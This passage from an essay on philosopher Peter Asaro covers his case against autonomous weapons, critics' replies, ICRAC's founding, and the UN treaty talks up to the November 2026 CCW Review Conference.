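The case for such a machine is serious. Frightened, angry and exhausted soldiers sometimes kill civilians. A robot could hold its fire until the target was confirmed, because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. If robots killed fewer civilians than soldiers did in the same battles, a commander who sent soldiers would be choosing the extra deaths. The law might even favour using robots, since attackers must take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons. In 2011 Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the Red Cross, said one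 could argue that a commander must consider remote-controlled weapons or robots where they would do less harm to civilians. But he also doubted that anyone could program a truly autonomous weapon to obey the law.

Asaro has a practical answer and a principled one. The practical answer is that we can get the benefits of autonomous weapons without making them autonomous. Remote control already takes soldiers out of danger, which removes much of their fear. If a program could tell civilians from combatants better than any person, it could advise the person who decides. He says a more precise weapon makes better conduct possible, but someone can still use it to commit a crime.

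This works well as long as the human and the machine do better together than the machine alone, which is an empirical question. Operators might overrule good advice or approve everything, and the enemy might jam the radio link needed for remote control. If human decisions then led to more civilian deaths, Asaro would have to rely on his principle that a human must review the decision even when the machine is "measurably better". He openly accepts this, but doesn't say how many extra deaths would be too many, which the victims' families could fairly ask.

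He separates whether a machine *could* make such decisions well from whether it *ought* to make them at all, but his premises are harder to separate. Some clearly depend on the technology. In 2012 he wrote that no known computer system could consider contradictory perspectives on a legal case and draw insight from them, and that this might well be impossible. Language models can now set out rival readings of a rule and argue for either, so this premise is much weaker than it was. That doesn't show they could do it reliably in battle, with poor sensors and an enemy trying to fool them.

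Greater accuracy would not undermine Asaro's claim that machines are not moral agents, but a change in what machines are might. He stated the claim without exception in 2025, though in 2016 he had allowed that artificial agents might become moral agents. If one did, his UN argument would not apply to it. His 2012 argument still would, because it holds that the law requires a human as well as a moral agent.

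That leaves the principle that humans must judge humans, which no advance in technology could refute. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who oppose a ban, said that one either accepts such a principle or does not. Asaro replied that it is already implicit in the law of war and in due process. I think, as most readers probably would, that he is right about how the law reads; 

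but the authors of the Geneva Conventions had only human soldiers to write for, so their wording is weak evidence that they meant to exclude anything else. States could also change the law.

Anderson and Waxman also argued that these weapons were inevitable and would arrive in small steps, which would make a ban unworkable. Answering as a historian of technology, Asaro wrote that inventions such as the light bulb look inevitable only afterwards, and that a ban can work without being perfect. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions did not end the use of these weapons, but they made them less profitable to make and more politically damaging to use.

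Other critics question the appeal to dignity. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, says Asaro's conclusion clearly states what he calls "Prohibitionism", and proposes an approach that leaves open whether some autonomous weapons could show basic respect for human dignity. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* calls it odd, at least on the surface, to complain that machines would dehumanise war, which rarely feels humane to those in it. Amanda Sharkey (2018) is closer to Asaro but points out that dignity is ambiguous and that other weapons violate it too. She advises opponents of autonomous weapons to use several kinds of argument.

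In 2012, Asaro warned that states might go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers, and that automated systems could escalate a conflict before any leader had decided to. He compared such escalation to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to push the Dow Jones average down by about 1,000 points. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* lists similar dangers, including arms races and failures that cascade at machine speed. These worries don't depend on a theory of dignity, and better machines could make some of the dangers worse, since states would have more reason to buy the machines.

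### From soldiers to police

Asaro said in 2012 that his principle also covered policing, border control and prisons. In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro (2016) examined police robots that use force. The law gives police officers less freedom to use violence than soldiers. Police may use it only in certain circumstances, such as to protect people from an immediate threat, so a robot would have to judge what a person is about to do. Engineers might teach it to recognise raised hands, but that is a small part of the problem. Asaro called on researchers to stop designing robots that use violence against people.

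That July, police in Dallas had used a remote-controlled robot to deliver a bomb that killed a gunman. A person made the decision, so the robot was not autonomous by Asaro's definition. He worried about what might follow, and said in a press excerpt on his Stanford profile that he hoped it would not lead to a whole series of designs for the police.

His article *AI Ethics in Predictive Policing*, which The New School lists under 2019, concerns software that does not itself use force. The article contrasts two ways of using data about violence in Chicago. The police had a list that scored people by their risk of involvement in a shooting, as victim or attacker, while a city programme offered summer jobs to young people in violent neighbourhoods. Asaro calls the first approach a model of threat and the second an ethics of care. Officers who receive such a list still make their own decisions,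 but it has already identified certain people to them as dangerous.

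## Founding ICRAC and campaigning for a treaty

In September 2009 Asaro met three other scholars, Jürgen Altmann, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow, in Sheffield, England, with one of the four taking part electronically. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recalled in *Armed military robots* that the four had read one another's papers and were all worried by military plans for armed robots. The US armed forces had included autonomous weapons in their planning documents since the early 2000s, but governments had not begun to discuss the ethical and humanitarian problems with one another. The four founded ICRAC to press them to do so.

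New Scientist described the founders as a robotics expert, a physicist, a bioethicist and a philosopher, according to ICRAC's collection of early press reports. Sharkey, the robotics expert, was a professor at the University of Sheffield and already well known in the British press for warning about robots at war. Altmann, a physicist in Dortmund, also did peace research and studied how treaties could limit uncrewed vehicles. Sparrow was a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia. Asaro, the philosopher, had been writing for two years about who should be held responsible for the harm robots do.

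### What the founders asked for

The four did not draft a treaty. In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) they called for an urgent discussion of arms control for military robots and proposed five points for it:

1. Armed robots might make governments readier to go to war.
2. States could prohibit the development, deployment and use of armed autonomous systems, since "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".
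3. They could limit the range and weapons of remotely operated systems, and stop states from stationing them where they threaten other countries.
4. They could ban nuclear weapons on any uncrewed system.
5. They could ban robot weapons in space.

The second point became the main demand of the later campaign, and it is the one that Asaro's moral argument supports. That argument gives no reason to limit a long-range drone with a human pilot, because a person decides when it fires. The case for the third point is closer to traditional arms control, which is meant to keep states from frightening one another into war, whether or not a person controls the weapons.

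The founders held their first large workshop in Berlin the following year, with money from the German Foundation for Peace Research and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust. Their 2013 editorial dates the workshop to September 2010, but ICRAC dates the resulting statement to October. October is more likely, since a New York Times article from late November dated the workshop to the previous month.

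The Berlin Statement went further than the mission statement in two ways. First, its signatories wanted at least one person to be "personally responsible and legally accountable" for every decision to use force and for its foreseeable consequences. This covered decisions to kill or injure someone, to start a fight between military units and to start a war. Second, they set out more detailed limits on remotely operated weapons. A treaty would restrict how far they could travel, how long they could operate, what they could carry and how many of each class a state could field. It would also restrict armed systems below a minimum size.

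The signatories allowed exceptions where militaries had long used automation, or where only automation could protect people from an immediate threat. An automatic gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship would probably qualify. Asaro signed the Berlin statement two years before he wrote that every use of force needs an informed human decision, so he was willing to compromise long before 2025. His 2025 position on tanks still goes further than its exceptions, which were mainly for established or defensive uses.

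Militaries often argue that robots will have to decide for themselves because humans are too slow to fight other robots. In response, the signatories accepted that their rule might make armed robots less effective, particularly against one another, and welcomed this as a form of arms control. But a state will accept slower weapons only if it can trust its enemies to do the same. The signatories called the rule "verifiable" in their statement but did not explain how an inspector would verify it. This is a serious gap because a remotely operated drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software.

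A majority of the participants voted for the text, and 21 people signed it, including all four founders. It opens with a note that participants disagreed about the wording and about the underlying ethics, policy and political strategy. Some participants could not vote or sign because of the institutions they worked for.

The Register, which mocked the founders' credentials, also argued that if American drone attacks in Afghanistan and Pakistan stopped, crewed bombers would replace them and kill more people. It added that human beings had made the decisions at Dresden and in the fire raids on Tokyo. The first point is a reasonable objection to limits on remotely operated drones, although it assumes that the bombing would continue without drones. The second shows that human control does not prevent atrocities, but the signatories had asked for human control so that someone would be held accountable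 for them.

### From a committee to a coalition

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons, was among the first campaigners to approach ICRAC. He had worked to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, and discussed the founders' concerns with other groups. In February 2012 Human Rights Watch asked ICRAC how those concerns related to the law of war, and the two organisations began to work together.

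That October, Human Rights Watch met in New York with ICRAC, Article 36, the peace group IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament. They decided to form a coalition and campaign for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The coalition had eight founding members, according to The New School's *SPE Professor Peter Asaro Accepts the Golden Dove for Peace Prize*, so two more organisations probably joined after the meeting.

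Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, its case against autonomous weapons, in November 2012. Three days later, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on developing such weapons. A coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at the British Parliament on 23 April 2013. In a report, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked every state to suspend at least the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots until countries had agreed on rules.

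The coalition asked for less than ICRAC had. Its treaty would not cover remotely operated drones or the nuclear and space weapons in ICRAC's mission statement. This was probably sensible, since many states already had drones and would have fought to keep them, while few had invested much in fully autonomous weapons. But even a successful campaign would not address most of the founders' original list.

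The founders had decided in Berlin to edit a special issue of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, which appeared in June 2013. They wanted to draw in researchers who studied the ethics of computing but had not yet written about weapons. Asaro edited the issue with the other three founders and co-wrote the introduction, but did not contribute a separate article.

The issue covered more than the case for a ban. It included Hellström's paper on the moral responsibility of military robots. Ryan Tonkens took a more radical view than the founders, arguing that engineers should program autonomous robots to be pacifists or not build them at all. Mark Coeckelbergh examined the worry that distance makes killing too easy for drone pilots. He pointed out that their cameras also show their targets in unusual detail, which may make killing harder.

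Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had both signed the Berlin Statement, wrote that a blanket ban would face problems in defining autonomy and checking what a robot can do. They suggested that the American president first set limits on US weapons by executive order, in the hope that other countries would follow and the limits would become a principle of international law. Altmann preferred arms control and wanted it to cover remotely operated vehicles too. He conceded that a complete ban on new armed vehicles of this kind was unlikely in the short to medium term.

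### The first UN meeting

Delegates from 87 countries met in Geneva for four days in May 2014 for the first multilateral talks on autonomous weapons, held under the CCW. Sharkey debated Ronald Arkin on whether the weapons could comply with the law of war, and Asaro spoke on the moral case for keeping humans in control of the decision to kill. ICRAC's members also made statements every day and took part in three lunchtime events for delegates.

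Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban. The Czech Republic and Israel spoke of the weapons' advantages. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK stressed meaningful human control over attacks, while the United States preferred the term "appropriate" human involvement, which is looser and gives each military more discretion.

Two days later, *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* (Sharkey, 2014) announced that ICRAC had achieved the first part of its mission. The claim is fair, since the founders had asked for a discussion and governments were now having one. But Sharkey's quotation of the mission statement left out the last three of its five points, which the meeting had not been called to discuss. It is also hard to say how much ICRAC contributed, because Human Rights Watch, Heyns and the rest of the coalition had pushed governments in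 the same direction.

### Asaro's offices and the Golden Dove

Asaro continued to represent ICRAC at the UN. In March 2019 he welcomed a shift in the CCW talks from defining the technology to discussing how humans should control it. He was vice-chair of ICRAC by that August, when he delivered its comments on a draft text, according to ICRAC's news page. The New School still called him vice-chair in 2024, but some other biographies call him co-chair.

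By September 2026, ICRAC listed him as chair on its members' page. He probably became chair between those two dates, but the page is not reliable evidence of when, because it still lists him as an associate professor and the latest dated publication it lists is from 2013.

In 2024 Asaro was vice-chair of the steering committee of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that by then had more than 250 member organisations in 70 countries. That October he went to Rome to accept the Golden Dove for Peace on its behalf. Archivio Disarmo, an Italian disarmament organisation, gives the prize each year to four journalists and to one international figure or organisation. Earlier winners include Nelson Mandela and Amnesty International.

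The prize went to the campaign rather than to Asaro, whose name appears in brackets after the campaign's in Archivio Disarmo's list of winners (2024). In his speech, Asaro warned that algorithms could help hide who was responsible for war crimes. He also hoped that a treaty on autonomous weapons could be a model for governing AI in civilian life, as Stop Killer Robots reported.

Asaro helped found ICRAC, made an influential argument for a ban and has presented ICRAC's views to diplomats since 2014, but the coalition behind the campaign did the lobbying. It credits its members collectively with persuading states to adopt the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, spoke for it in the press during the 2026 talks.

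### How the treaty talks reached November 2026

The CCW works by consensus, so in practice any of its 128 member states can veto a decision. In November 2023 they agreed only to "consider and formulate" the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024). That wording let them work on a text without promising to negotiate it or make it binding.

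Supporters of a treaty therefore also turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. In November 2024 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, to hold talks in New York open to every state, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reported. At the resulting consultations in May 2025, Asaro delivered ICRAC's statements on ethics and technical problems, and Matthew Breay Bolton, another member, delivered its statement on security.

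The committee's later resolutions won similar support. Stop Killer Robots counted 156 states in favour in November 2025, and its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 in October 2026. These votes show that most governments want to keep working on the problem, though some that voted in favour might not sign a treaty.

Stop Killer Robots' August 2026 briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, counted 130 countries that had at some point supported a legally binding instrument and more than 70 that were ready to negotiate from the CCW expert group's text. The campaign also warned that the text did not deal with weapons that target people, the category Asaro most wants to ban, so even a treaty that followed the text closely might have disappointed him.

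The campaign argued that time was short because armies were already using autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. But Keaten (2026), in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, reported that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any use on the battlefield when they jointly called for new rules in August. Such use is hard to confirm partly because an observer who sees a drone strike cannot easily tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

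### Why some states oppose a treaty

The United States would largely leave each state to control its own weapons under existing law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian. Russia and Israel also resisted a timetable for binding rules. In October, 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict mandate to negotiate, but the UK did not join them.

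The American position has some merit. The rules on distinction and proportionality already cover every weapon, including new ones, so a commander who releases an autonomous weapon into a crowd of civilians breaks the law even without a new treaty. This objection to a treaty is especially awkward for Asaro because he argues that the law of war already implies that a human must decide. If he is right, a treaty would only repeat an existing duty.

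The best reply is that states do not agree that they have this duty. Some speak of meaningful control and others of appropriate involvement, and if each state sets its own controls, each will also decide what the law requires of it. A treaty would give them a common standard, but it would also limit what they could build, which may be the larger obstacle to agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop such weapons.

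### The Review Conference and after

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed that it launch negotiations. Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates never formally adopted an agenda, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official told Deen (2026) in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. They talked informally all week. By midweek, 98 states had backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

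Løvold (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the text changed, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, though he works for Lex International, which wants a treaty. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday this became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand, and overnight it became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

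The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The campaign has the better case. States will now work on an instrument, which is slightly more than a set of elements, but they have not agreed that it will be legally binding, and any one of them can still block it.

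States that want a treaty have two ways around the veto. One is Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a state propose a new protocol in writing. The UN must then convene a conference to negotiate it if a majority of members, 65 states, agree. By August, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, but some of them may have meant negotiations that included the United States and Russia.

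The other way is to leave the CCW, as governments did when they negotiated the ban on cluster munitions in the Oslo Process. Deen's source expects supporters to wait for the results of the next two years of talks, while Løvold thinks they already have to go elsewhere. A treaty made outside the CCW could be much stricter than anything Russia would accept. But it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they chose to join, so at first it would mostly restrain countries that were already willing to accept its limits.
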